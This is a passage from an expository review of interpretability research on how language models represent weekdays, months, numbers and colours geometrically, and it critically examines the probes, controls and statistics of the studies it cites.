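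A circle can appear as a cluster of similar directions. In GPT-2, Engels and colleagues sorted about 25,000 directions into 1,000 clusters, rebuilt the activations from one cluster at a time and plotted the principal components. Three clusters formed rings, which showed weekdays, months and the years of the twentieth century in order, although the years of a century don't repeat in a cycle. They also found rings of weekdays and months in Mistral 7B, where "winter" fell between December and January. The first component mostly captured the strength of the activation, which determines the size of the ring, so the whole shape is closer to a cone.

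They then used two scores to measure how well each shape met their test for a two-dimensional feature:

- **Separability:** the lowest mutual information between the two coordinates at any rotation. Mutual information measures how much one coordinate reveals about the other. It falls to zero if some rotation makes them independent, but on a circle, knowing the horizontal position always narrows the vertical position to two values at most.
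- **Mixture:** the largest share of points that fit inside a narrow band around a straight line. A high share suggests that the plane combines features that don't occur together. A circle puts few points in any such band.

Engels and colleagues ranked the 1,000 clusters by the two scores combined. Weekdays came 9th, twentieth-century years 15th and months 28th. The scores measure only how the points are distributed, and the researchers were unsure why they found so few other interpretable shapes.

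Prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" test whether models use the circles. Llama 3 8B answered 29 of 49 weekday questions and 143 of 144 month questions correctly, and Mistral 7B answered 31 and 125. GPT-2 has clear circles too but answered only 8 and 10, about what guessing would give, so having a circle is not enough for a model to do calendar arithmetic.

For Llama and Mistral, Engels and colleagues reduced the activation at the starting day to its top five principal components. They fitted a linear probe that maps the reduced activation for day number α to the point (cos 2πα/7, sin 2πα/7), using 12 instead of 7 for months. They then moved the activation to another day's point and replaced the part outside the circle's plane with its average across prompts.

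The experiment included 294 interventions for weekdays and 1,584 for months. In the early layers, changing the circle alone had almost the same effect as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt naming a different day. The effect disappeared around layers 15 to 17, where attention copies the starting day to the final token. This is strong evidence that the circle is enough to carry the day through the early layers, although the averaging removed any other representation that might normally work alongside it.

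The plane that the sparse autoencoder found worked nearly as well at layer 8 of Mistral, where moving the day within it put the new answer's score 2.01 ahead of the original's, compared with 2.58 for the plane fitted to the prompts. Applied at layer 6, the fitted plane had no effect, while the autoencoder's still gave a lead of 2.32. The autoencoder was trained on general text, which may explain why its plane was less tied to one layer.

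### Is there anything between Monday and Tuesday?

If a model represents the days of the week as a continuous ring, Monday evening should lie between Monday and Tuesday. Engels and colleagues found some support for this in Mistral, where "very early on Monday" shifted the activation towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" shifted it towards Tuesday. But *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) repeated the test with clock times in Llama-3.1-8B and found that they shifted activations by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

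They also changed the activation at "Wednesday" in prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving it halfway to the next day along the ring changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large change along a direction outside the ring, taken from the difference between late and early times, moved the prediction by one to two hours. The model therefore represents the time of day almost entirely outside the weekday plane.

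Making the day uncertain doesn't fill the gaps between days either. When prompts went from naming one day firmly to splitting the odds between two, activations mostly moved towards the centre of the ring and stayed in line with one of the days. Gupta and colleagues also examined 32,799 short excerpts of web text ending in a weekday. The activations for each day were widely scattered, but most of the scatter came from context that shifted all seven days together. Once they subtracted this shift, seven separate clusters remained.

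Finally, Gupta and colleagues moved activations around the ring in equal steps at layer 2 and measured the effect on later layers. The effect was small near each day and large between days, as we would expect from seven distinct states. The same movement at layer 28, close to the output, gave a smoother change, which may be why earlier work described the ring as continuous. Part of the stepped pattern comes from the model's scores for the seven weekday names, but a weaker version remained when they excluded those scores. The swaps by Engels and colleagues are also consistent with seven states, since they moved activations only from one day's position to another's.

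## Are numbers laid out on a straight line, a logarithmic line or a set of waves?

Researchers have reported four arrangements of whole numbers, often in the same models, even though whole numbers look like an easier case than cities or dates because their digits give their value. Some researchers recovered a number's size with a linear probe, while others found a line on which large numbers are closer together, a separate circle for each decimal digit, or a mixture of waves of many lengths. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of numbers and probes, and several of these arrangements can exist in the same activations.

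### Recovering the size of a number

Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024), in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, gave Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B and Mistral 7B 9,000 addition questions, with 1,000 for each number length from two to ten digits. Like Gurnee and Tegmark, they fitted probes by ridge regression, using the activation at a number's last digit. The probes predicted log₂ x instead of the number x itself, because the raw values covered too wide a range for a stable fit. "Linearly" in the title therefore means that a weighted sum of the activation's components gives the logarithm of the number.

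R² was high at every layer, and a small neural network did no better than the linear probe. But fewer than half of the predictions at any layer came within 1% of the true number.

Length alone could also explain most of the high R². When lengths are spread evenly from two to ten digits, a probe that detected only the number of digits would already reach an R² of about 0.99. In the first layer of Llama-2-7B, the predictions fell into flat bands, which suggests that the probe was mostly detecting length. By layer 10, they followed the true values closely. As a control, Zhu and colleagues trained probes to predict a random number of the same length as those in the question. These probes did worse than the ones for the real numbers, so the activations contain information about more than length.

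A linear probe reveals little about how the model spaces numbers, because the researcher chooses the target values. AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (*Number Representations in LLMs*, 2025) looked for the spacing with principal components, which need no target values. They took numbers from groups around successive powers of ten, such as 981 to 1,020, and put them in prompts like "12=12, 1003=1003, 7=7, 985=". They kept the numbers the model copied correctly, projected the activation at the last equals sign onto the first principal component, and averaged the projections within each group.

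They then measured how the gaps between neighbouring groups grow, assuming that each gap is β times the one before. If a model spaced numbers evenly, the gap from 1,000 to 10,000 would be ten times the gap from 100 to 1,000, so β would be 10. On a logarithmic line, all the gaps are equal and β is 1. Values below 1 mean stronger compression than on a logarithmic line.

| Model | Rank correlation, numbers | Rank correlation, letter strings | β, principal component | β, supervised projection |
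|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.97 | 0.45 | 0.83 | 2.62 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.54 | 4.65 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.95 | 0.11 | 0.58 | 1.15 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.96 | 0.89 | 1.05 | 14.87 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.41 | 0.56 | 1.14 | 2.00 |
| Llama-3.2-1B (Instruct) | 0.93 | 0.57 | 1.33 | 1.93 |

In five of the six models, the first principal component puts the numbers in nearly the right order, and their spacing is much closer to logarithmic than to even. The sixth, Llama-3.1-8B, orders them too poorly for its β to mean much.

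Longer numbers usually take more tokens, so the apparent number line could reflect length rather than value. AlQuabeh and colleagues therefore ran the same analysis on strings of random letters with matching lengths. In Pythia and Mistral, the first component ordered the letter strings almost as well as the numbers, which weakens the evidence for a true number line in those two models. In all six models, though, one component accounted for more of the variation among numbers than among letter strings.

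The last column uses partial least squares, which searches for the direction that varies most closely with the true numbers. This method raised β in every model, although the value for Mistral is very uncertain (±8.28). Among thousands of dimensions, a supervised method can find a more evenly spaced direction even when that direction accounts for little of the variation in the activations.

### A circle for each digit

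*Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2024) reports that when Llama 3 8B added seven numbers at a time, most of its wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. If the model stored an answer such as 833 as a point on a line, a small disturbance should instead turn it into 831 or 834. When the number of terms varied from four to eight, about 80% of the errors involved a single wrong digit. The model also had to pick the larger of two numbers that differed in only one digit. It was wrong 6% of the time when the units differed and 8% when the hundreds differed, even though the second kind of gap is a hundred times as large.

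Levy and Geva fitted a separate probe for each digit, like the weekday probe of Engels and colleagues but with ten points on the circle instead of seven. The angle of the predicted point gives the digit, and combining the digits gives the number. They used the numbers up to 2,000, fitting the probes on 1,800 and testing on the other 200. From layer 3 onwards, the probes got every digit right for 91% of the test numbers in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B. When they wrote the numbers in other bases, accuracy was usually below 20%. A single circle for the whole number gave the exact value less than 1% of the time.

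Tokenization doesn't explain the result. Mistral has one token per digit, which might encourage a code based on digits, but Llama 3 has a separate token for each number from 0 to 999 and has to learn from the surrounding text that "375" and "325" share two digits.

To test whether Llama uses these circles, Levy and Geva gave it prompts such as "375 + 0 =" and moved one digit to the opposite side of its circle, which should change the digit by 5. Moving the tens digit of 375, for example, should produce 325. The model gave exactly the intended number in 10% to 15% of cases and came close in about half. A similar intervention on a linear code succeeded less than 1% of the time. The circles therefore affect the output, but the success rate was modest even after the change was amplified 19-fold. Levy and Geva acknowledge that Llama may also represent the same number in other ways.

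One of Zhu and colleagues' experiments also supports a digit code. In Mistral 7B, a probe on the third token of a long number can recover the value of the first three digits together. They asked the model for 5678 + 1234 and replaced the activation at the 7 with the activation at the third 9 in 9999. If the later layers relied on the value of all three digits, the model should have treated 5678 as 9998. Instead it answered 6932, which is 5698 + 1234, so only the single digit at that token affected the answer.

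### Fourier features

The circle for the units digit is an example of a *Fourier feature*. For a number n and a period T, the feature is the pair

(cos 2πn/T, sin 2πn/T)

which gives the position of n within a cycle of length T, like the hand of a clock. A model can identify a number by combining several clocks that run at different speeds. The table gives the angles for four numbers on four clocks.

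| Number | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | 180° | 144° | 252° | 133.2° |
| 38 | 0° | 216° | 288° | 136.8° |
| 47 | 180° | 144° | 252° | 169.2° |
| 137 | 180° | 144° | 252° | 133.2° |

The numbers 37 and 47 differ by 10, which is a multiple of 2, 5 and 10, so they have the same position on the first three clocks and differ only on the clock with period 100. That clock places 37 and 38 close together, but the faster clocks place them far apart. The numbers 37 and 137 have the same position on all four clocks, so telling them apart requires a longer period, such as 1,000.

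Numbers that are close in value aren't necessarily close in such a code. If all four circles have a radius of 1, the distance from 37 to 47 is 0.62, while the distance from 37 to 38 is 2.40. A model can change this by making some circles larger than others.

Digit circles and Fourier features are closely related. The units circle is the same as a Fourier feature with period 10. The tens circle resembles a feature with period 100 but moves in steps. It places every number from 30 to 39 at the same point, whereas the period-100 feature moves smoothly from 108° to 140.4° over those numbers.

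A linear probe can also recover a number's size from waves alone. For any n between 0 and 1,000:

n = 500 − (1000/π) × [sin(2πn/1000) + ½ sin(4πn/1000) + ⅓ sin(6πn/1000) + …]

A linear probe on Fourier features computes a weighted sum of waves. With only the ten slowest waves, the probe reaches an R² of 0.94 for evenly spread numbers, but its typical error is about 70. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) proves a more general version of this result. A linear probe may therefore recover a number's approximate size but not its exact value even if the model encodes numbers as waves.

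### Finding the waves in trained models

Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, looked for waves in the embedding matrix, which the model uses before any layer processes the text. They chose Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 models, which have one vector for each number from 0 to 999. Since there is only one example of each number, a useful probe has to identify numbers absent from its training data.

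The study compared four probes on the same vectors. Two were regressions, one predicting the value directly and the other passing its prediction through an exponential, which suits a logarithmic code. The other two compared each vector with a template for every number and chose the best match. One built its templates from the number's binary digits and the other from sines and cosines. The sine and cosine templates all combine the same waves, so learning how to combine them for some numbers also determines the templates for the rest.

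The probe based on waves was the most accurate in nearly every model. In Llama 3 1B it misidentified only four of 1,000 numbers: 0, 4, 977 and 999. Its accuracy fell to zero when the researchers shuffled the vectors among the numbers, so it wasn't succeeding just because it could fit any data.

OLMo 2 32B was the exception. Its number vectors showed little sign of waves and the probe did poorly on them, but the model got only 0.05% of additions and 0.37% of subtractions wrong. Accurate arithmetic therefore doesn't require waves in the input vectors, though later layers could still create them.

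*Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) tracked the waves through the layers of six models. Its improved probe learns the frequency, height and starting point of each wave, and was tested on numbers in ordinary text, including recipes and algebra word problems. The probe identified over 90% of unseen numbers in most cases, and did worst mainly in the first and last layers. In Llama 3.2 1B, a probe fitted at one middle layer usually worked at the others too.

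The same probe worked on calendar words. When fitted on eleven months, it placed the missing month correctly in 11 of 12 trials. For weekdays, it was correct in 6 of 7. The error was always on the first item in the list, even when the researchers reversed the list, so they suspect a flaw in how the probe handles zero.

Štefánik and colleagues compared eight models using representational similarity analysis, which measures the distances between all pairs of items in each model and checks whether two models' distances follow the same pattern. The models' vectors therefore don't need to have the same number of dimensions. For every pair of models, the number vectors were arranged more similarly than the vectors for 1,000 random word fragments, although the Phi models matched the others less well.

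They also ranked the frequencies in each model's number vectors by strength, and the 63 strongest were the same in all the models. The exact match is partly a result of the cutoff, because they chose 63 as the largest one that gave perfect agreement. But a sequence of 1,000 numbers has about 500 possible frequencies, so the match is still far beyond chance. Random word fragments showed no such match.

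Štefánik and colleagues call the structure "almost perfectly universal", which goes beyond their evidence. Their tests across layers don't include OLMo 2 32B because they lacked the hardware for models with more than 30 billion parameters. Shared frequencies don't guarantee that models encode the same information. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) found strong periodic patterns even in classical word embeddings, but could cleanly recover remainders after division from only some of the systems it tested.

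In a steering experiment, Štefánik and colleagues took arithmetic problems that the models got wrong and shifted the activations towards the wave pattern for the correct answer. This fixed up to 30% of multiplication errors and 42% of division errors, so the models can evidently turn such a pattern into an answer. But they supplied the correct answer and chose the best steering strength for each layer, so the result doesn't establish that faulty waves caused the original errors.

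### Is a logarithmic line enough?

*Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) proposes that the linear and logarithmic findings describe the same curve, which is logarithmic overall but nearly straight over short stretches, so a linear probe works well there. The geometric claim is correct, because between 500 and 600 a logarithm departs from a straight line by at most about 2% of its rise over that range, compared with 58% between 1 and 1,000.

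This could explain why studies of narrow ranges report even spacing, as AlQuabeh and colleagues also suggest. It doesn't explain the result of Zhu and colleagues, whose numbers ran from 10 to almost 10 billion. Their probes predicted the logarithm, and they don't report a comparison with a linear target, although Cacioli describes them as finding that a linear target fits better. A logarithmic line would produce the result Zhu and colleagues report, so the two findings don't conflict.

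Cacioli's own experiment used 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. Each number appeared in five short sentences, such as "The number 70 is a quantity", and Cacioli averaged its activations across them. Cacioli then measured the distance between the averaged activations for every pair of numbers and tested whether it grew with the difference between the numbers' values, their logarithms or some power of their values.

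Throughout the second half of the layers, logarithms predicted the distances better than plain differences did. In Llama's best layers, logarithms reached an R² of 0.83 to 0.88, compared with 0.14 to 0.32 for plain differences. Logarithms were also the better predictor for durations and physical distances. The number of digits separately accounted for 8% to 15% of the variation, compared with 55% to 63% for the logarithm, so digit count alone doesn't explain the pattern.

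Cacioli planned to look for waves only if these smooth curves fitted badly, with an R² below 0.20 in most layers. The paper reports a lowest R² of 0.68, although elsewhere it calls the same figure a correlation. Cacioli therefore did not search for waves, and concluded that there was no evidence of periodic structure left to explain.

That conclusion is too strong. An R² of 0.68 leaves about a third of the variation unexplained, and the choice of numbers made short-period waves very hard to detect. Of the 26 numbers, 16 are multiples of 10, and the only other number above 10 is 15. All multiples of 10 fall at the same point on the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10, so those waves add nothing to the distances between these numbers.

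The success of the wave probes also doesn't rule out a logarithmic line. In a code made only of Fourier features, distance depends only on the difference between two numbers, so 5 and 10 would be as far apart as 995 and 1,000. The compression that AlQuabeh and colleagues and Cacioli measured must therefore come from something else in the activations. A wave probe would still succeed with that component present, because it can give no weight to directions that don't improve its predictions.

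Most plausibly, activations combine a compressed measure of size with periodic components that identify the exact number. Earlier research on addition, which Kadlčík and colleagues cite, found a similar combination in the form of a helix.

Cacioli also tested whether the logarithmic direction affects how Llama compares quantities such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight". At layer 5, moving activations along this direction changed the model's choice probabilities 4.1 times as much as moving them in random directions, but the ratio was only 1.2 at layer 23, where the logarithmic pattern is strongest. These results apply only to the direction tested, which is itself uncertain because Cacioli had to fit 4,096 weights to just 26 numbers.

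### How the method affects the shape

The same probe can look excellent or useless depending on how it is scored. Suppose a linear probe on the numbers from 0 to 999 has a typical error of 5. Its R² would be 0.9997, but if the errors follow a bell curve, rounding its output would give the exact number only about 8% of the time. Zhu and colleagues relied mainly on correlation and R², which can be high even when predictions are only roughly right. Levy and Geva counted exact matches, as did Kadlčík and colleagues, and this measure favours a code that separates neighbouring numbers.

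The range of numbers matters for a similar reason. When numbers have anywhere from two to ten digits, differences in size dominate, and an evenly spaced line would squeeze all the small numbers together. The repeating digits are much easier to see in numbers from 0 to 999. Most of the evidence for waves comes from this smaller range, where each number fits in a single token in the models that Štefánik and colleagues studied.

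Longer numbers take up several tokens, each with its own value between 0 and 999. Štefánik and colleagues could recover the value of the second-to-last token from the activation at the last token with 99% accuracy. Accuracy dropped quickly for numbers longer than three tokens and was close to zero for the token five places back. These models therefore don't seem to extend one set of waves to very large numbers.

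Tokenization also limits which tests are possible. Kadlčík and colleagues' test needs a separate vector for every number, so it can't work on a model like Mistral, which has vectors only for the ten digits. But *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) found circles in the deeper layers of Gemma, which also reads one digit at a time, and linear probes did poorly there.

The text around a number affects what a probe learns. In Llama 3.2 1B, Štefánik and colleagues found that probes fitted on artificial sums did badly on ordinary text, while probes fitted on ordinary text worked on both. Most of the other experiments used artificial prompts, so their probes may not work on the numbers in a news story or a recipe.

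### When numbers are also strings of digits

The text "911" can be a quantity or a telephone number. It is closer to "899" as a quantity but to "411" as a string. In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) tested whether models mix these two kinds of similarity. They asked six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to rate the similarity of every pair of numbers from 0 to 999. They compared the ratings with the difference between the numbers' logarithms and with the Levenshtein distance, the fewest digits one must insert, delete or replace to turn one string into the other.

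The table gives the average R² across the six models for a neutral question and for prompts that used the programming terms int() or str() to mark the numbers as integers or strings.

| Prompt | Logarithmic distance alone | String distance alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.61 | 0.21 | 0.73 |
| Marked as integers | 0.65 | 0.16 | 0.72 |
| Marked as strings | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.62 |

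Context changes the relative weight of the two components but removes neither. Even when the prompt states that the values are integers, the models rate numbers with similar digits as more alike. Using plain differences instead of logarithms lowered the combined R² in the neutral condition from 0.73 to 0.57, which is consistent with the evidence for compression.

Writing the numbers in an unfamiliar base made string similarity more important. For Llama-3.1-70B, the R² for string distance rose from 0.11 in base 10 to 0.37 in base 4, while the R² for logarithmic distance fell from 0.78 to 0.34. This may be because the model has seen few numbers in base 4 and falls back on comparing the digits.

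These are ratings, so they don't directly show the shape of the activations. Marjieh and colleagues also fitted linear probes to Llama-3.1-8B's activations just before it gave its rating, and found both kinds of distance. But the prompt asked for a comparison, so the model may have calculated these distances for the task instead of storing numbers that way.

The mixture can also lead to wrong answers. In another test, the models had to choose which of two chemical concentrations was closer to a target. With a target of 331, the options might be 231 and 357. The correct answer is 357, which is only 26 away, but models sometimes chose options like 231, which differs from the target by a single digit.

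## Does colour in text-trained models match colour as people see it?

Writers often state where a city is or when a person died, but they have less reason to describe how similar two colours look. People know that orange looks closer to red than to blue because they have seen all three. Philosophers since Locke have doubted that anyone born blind could have coherent knowledge of colour. A model trained only on text has never seen a colour either, so it has to learn these similarities from how people write.

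Researchers can check the result against human vision using CIELAB, a colour space whose three coordinates are lightness, position between green and red, and position between blue and yellow. The space is designed so that the distance between two colours corresponds to how different they look.

### Eighteen colour words in BERT

Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, started from a survey in which 51 speakers of American English named each of 330 colour samples, known as Munsell chips. They took the 18 most common names, including "red", "olive" and "lavender", and gave each a position in the CIELAB colour space by averaging the positions of the chips given that name.

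They then took a vector for each name from the large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, three early models with a few hundred million parameters each. They put every name into the same simple sentences, such as "i have a red skirt", to keep the context constant, and averaged the activations.

They used representational similarity analysis, as Štefánik and colleagues did for numbers. They ranked all 153 pairs of colour names by similarity, both in the model and in CIELAB, and scored the agreement between the two rankings with Kendall's τ. The table also includes fastText, a set of static word embeddings, and a baseline that counts which words occur within three words of each colour name.

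| Source of vectors | τ, best layer | τ, average over layers | Linear map to CIELAB (selectivity, best layer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.76 |
| RoBERTa | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.77 |
| ELECTRA | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.78 |
| fastText | 0.23 | – | 0.72 |
| Co-occurrence counts | 0.17 | – | 0.71 |

A τ of 0.24 means that about 62% of comparisons are in the right order, compared with 50% by chance. The match is weak but real, since it disappeared when Abdou and colleagues shuffled the colours. It comes mostly from broad groups of colours. In both BERT and CIELAB, violet is close to purple, lavender and pink and far from olive, black and gray, but the order within such groups doesn't consistently match.

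The similarity scores don't support Abdou and colleagues' conclusion that language models capture this structure markedly better than simpler methods do. FastText does as well as ELECTRA and almost as well as BERT, even though each language model's score is the best from its many layers. The language models' averages over layers are all below the fastText score. The highest τ in the study, 0.33, came from RoBERTa when it was given each colour name on its own, but its average over layers in that condition was only 0.02.

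Larger models seemed to match human colour perception better. Among four smaller versions of BERT, the best τ rose from 0.08 in the smallest to 0.16 in the largest, and only the largest gave a statistically significant match.

### What the linear map measures

The last column of the table looks much more impressive. Here Abdou and colleagues fitted a linear map from the models' vectors to the CIELAB coordinates of individual chips. A chip has no word of its own, so they gave it a weighted average of the vectors for the names people used. If 30 people called a chip "green" and 21 called it "turquoise", its vector would be:

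x = 0.59 × v(green) + 0.41 × v(turquoise)

Following Hewitt and Liang, they report selectivity, here the R² on unseen chips minus the R² with shuffled colours.

We can learn little about the models from these high scores, because the chips' vectors already contain the survey answers. BERT's vectors have 1,024 dimensions, and with only 18 names, a linear map can almost always send each name to any point we like. If it sends v(green) to the average green and v(turquoise) to the average turquoise, it will place the chip 41% of the way from green to turquoise, which is probably about right. This would work even if every name had a random vector.

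Shuffling the chips' colours doesn't reveal the problem, because it also breaks the link between the chips and their names. A better control would give each name a random vector and keep the survey answers. The scores in the table fit this explanation, since even simple co-occurrence counts reach 0.71. The language models' small advantage may still mean something, because the map's penalty on large weights makes some arrangements of vectors easier to use than others.

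### Warm and cool colours

The models' representations of warm colours such as red, orange and yellow matched CIELAB better on average than those of cool colours such as blue and green, in both the similarity analysis and the linear map. Abdou and colleagues connect this to a finding by Gibson and others that speakers of many languages communicate warm colours more efficiently. One proposed reason is that the objects people care about tend to be warm-coloured, while backgrounds tend to be cool. Abdou and colleagues suggest that this affects how people use colour words in writing, and therefore what models learn.

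The difference in the linear map has a simpler explanation. English speakers use "green" and "blue" for large parts of the chart, so many different chips get nearly the same vector, and the map has to place them at nearly the same point. That doesn't explain the difference in the similarity analysis, because that analysis has only one point per colour name.

Abdou and colleagues also looked for patterns of usage that predict a good match. Colour names that often appear in fixed phrases, such as "Red Army" and "Black Death", matched CIELAB less well, while names that describe a wide range of things matched better. Sentences that state an object's colour directly, such as "The banana is yellow", made no significant difference. These findings are tentative because they are based on only 18 names.

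### Learning colour names from examples

In *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, Patel and Pavlick (2022) tested whether four sizes of GPT-2 and the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 could name colours from their RGB codes. These codes give the amounts of red, green and blue light on a screen. Each prompt listed colours by code and name, then ended with a new code for the model to name.

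In the harder version, the prompt contained six basic colours and 57 others from the region around one of them, such as shades of red. The test colours came from elsewhere, such as shades of blue. In the easier version, Patel and Pavlick chose the examples from the whole colour space.

Many web pages list colour names next to their RGB codes, so a model might have memorised the pairs. To rule this out, Patel and Pavlick rotated the whole set of codes by 90, 180 or 270 degrees. Every name then had an unfamiliar code, but the distances between colours stayed the same. As a further control, they assigned the names to codes at random, which destroyed those distances.

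| Model and test colours | Original codes | Rotated codes | Random names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, from a new region | 23% | 21% | 11% |
| GPT-3, from the whole space | 42% | 41% | 14% |
| GPT-2 (1.5 billion), from a new region | 10% | 9% | 6% |

Rotating the colour space made almost no difference to GPT-3's performance, so memorised colour codes don't explain its success. The paper's text reports over 40% accuracy on a new region of the space, but its tables show 23%, and the higher figure is for the easier version of the task.

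The scoring was generous, because "red" counted as correct for "deep tuscan red". Every prompt included basic colours such as red and blue, so a model could earn credit by repeating the name of the most similar colour code in the prompt. Patel and Pavlick acknowledge that a rough sense of which numbers are close together may be enough for this task.

Requiring the exact name removes that shortcut. GPT-3 then scored 19% on a new region with the original codes and 20% with rotated ones, which suggests that it was using relationships between colour names learned from text. But it also scored 8% with random names, where the prompt should give no clue to which of about 300 names was right. Something other than colour structure must have helped, so the gap of about 12 points is better evidence that it used these relationships than the scores are.

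GPT-3's wrong answers were also fairly close, such as "wine" for dark red. On average, its answers were 96 units from the correct colour in RGB space, compared with 175 for a randomly chosen colour name.

Patel and Pavlick ran similar tests on directions, using grids of zeros with a single 1 marking a position. After seeing examples of directions on one side, such as north, east and northeast, GPT-3 named those on the other side correctly 30% of the time, and 29% after rotation. Guessing among the eight directions would give 13%. But after seeing only north, south, east and west, it did no better than guessing on directions that combine two of these, such as northeast, scoring 12%.

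### Six newer models and ten languages

Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo studied activations in six larger and newer models in *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (2026). Five were text-only, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, and the sixth, PaliGemma2, also accepts images. Their main dataset has 8,521 colour descriptions from a naming study in ten languages: English, Korean, Chinese, German, French, Spanish, Swedish, Polish, Russian and Portuguese. More than half are in English. A second dataset contains more inventive names, such as "garden's darkest night", in six languages.

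They averaged the activations over all the tokens in a description and measured the distance d between every pair of descriptions. They then converted each distance into a similarity:

K(i, j) = exp(−d(i, j)² / 2σ²)

where σ is the median distance. They did the same with CIELAB distances and compared the two tables of similarities using centred kernel alignment (CKA). This method subtracts the average similarities from each table and measures how well the remaining patterns agree. A score of 1 means the patterns are identical, and a score near 0 means they are unrelated.

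The table shows their results for the text-only models. The CIELAB scores come from samples of 122 English descriptions, and the language scores are averages over pairs of languages, using descriptions of the same colours.

| Model | Match with CIELAB, best layer | Match with CIELAB, final layer | Match between languages, before first layer | Match between languages, final layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
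| Gemma-2-2B | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.66 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.62 | 0.29 |

Loyola and colleagues conclude that the models share a geometry of colour language across languages but not a geometry of colour perception. They attribute the decline in later layers to training, which rewards predicting the next word rather than preserving how similar colours look.

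They describe the match with CIELAB as strongest in intermediate layers, but in these samples, Llama, Mistral and Qwen matched best before the first layer, where each token still has a fixed vector. Shared words could produce much of this early match. "Light blue" and "dark blue" both contain "blue", so their average vectors will be similar even if the vector for "blue" contains no information about colour. The match would then fade as later layers mix in context.

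This would also explain the largest effect in the study. English descriptions that contained one of eleven basic colour words, such as "bright red", matched CIELAB about four times as well as descriptions without one, such as "dull teal". In Llama, for example, the best scores were 0.36 with a basic word and 0.09 without. Loyola and colleagues take the difference as a sign that basic words call up well-defined colour categories, but descriptions with basic words are also much more likely to share a word. Giving every token a random vector would show how much of the match comes from overlap alone.

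The scores between languages may also be too high because some samples are small. CKA includes each description's similarity to itself, which is always 1, and this raises the score when the sample is small. Llama's final-layer match with CIELAB was 0.07 with up to 1,000 English descriptions and 0.14 with the samples of 122. The naming study has only 164 descriptions in Portuguese and 200 in Russian, so some of the language comparisons must also rest on small samples. Shuffling the colours in one language before comparing it with another would provide a baseline.

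### Similarity across the whole activation

The 2021 and 2026 results are closer than their conclusions suggest. Abdou and colleagues asked whether the match with CIELAB was better than chance, while Loyola and colleagues asked how close it came to perfect. A weak match is enough for a positive conclusion in the first study but not in the second. We can't compare τ and CKA directly, so the scores don't show whether the newer models do better than BERT.

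The choice of words matters. Abdou and colleagues used 18 common colour names, while Loyola and colleagues included descriptions such as "shark skin". The choice of layer matters too. In the newer models, the match with CIELAB at the final layer was between a third and two-thirds of its peak.

Both studies also compared whole activations, which represent many things besides colour. Two colour words can differ in how formal or common they are, and these differences affect the similarity score as much as differences in colour do, but a linear probe can ignore them. When Loyola and colleagues trained probes to separate warm colours from cool ones, accuracy at the best layer was 96.7% for Mistral 7B and 95.0% for Llama-3.1-8B, against 50% by chance. So some colour information is easy to decode even though the overall geometry only weakly resembles human perception. The task is fairly easy, however,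 because most English descriptions in the dataset contain a basic colour word.

Loyola and colleagues say that a layer's match with CIELAB predicts how well these probes perform. Their main example is a correlation of 0.70 across Llama's layers on the inventive names, and some other measures of the match gave correlations as high as 0.96. But they calculated 120 such correlations, and only 12.5% were statistically significant, so the connection is not reliable.

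The arrangement of colours can also be clearer when only a few directions are considered. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* plots an OpenAI embedding model's representations of colour names on the first three principal components. The names form a rough loop in the order of the colour wheel: red, purple, blue, green, yellow, orange. The inputs were all versions of the same sentence, so differences in context can't explain the loop.

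The selection of names made a loop easier to find. The researchers removed dull and very bright colours, outliers, and names that didn't obviously refer to a colour, such as fruits and gemstones, which left colours that differed mainly in hue. Distances around the loop matched differences in hue only loosely. The researchers call the fit "weakly plausible", whereas a similar test on the days of the year gave a correlation of 0.97. The loop is good evidence that this model puts hues in the right order, but not that it spaces them as people do or represents lightness and saturation correctly.

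*Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures* (2023) compared GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's similarity ratings for 93 colours with ratings from 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 with atypical colour vision. GPT-4's pattern of ratings looked very similar to that of people with typical colour vision. However, the comparison used the models' ratings, not their activations. GPT-4 also may not have learned about colour from text alone, because OpenAI designed it to accept images too.

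## Do the probes find a map, or only labels such as country and century?

A latitude probe can score well on a model that has only a separate label for each country, because the probe can supply each country's average latitude itself. For example, the invented probe below has weights of 62 for Norway, 0 for Kenya and −35 for Chile.

| Place | True latitude | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Tromsø, Norway | 70 | 62 |
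| Bergen, Norway | 60 | 62 |
| Lodwar, Kenya | 3 | 0 |
| Mombasa, Kenya | −4 | 0 |
| Arica, Chile | −18 | −35 |
| Punta Arenas, Chile | −53 | −35 |

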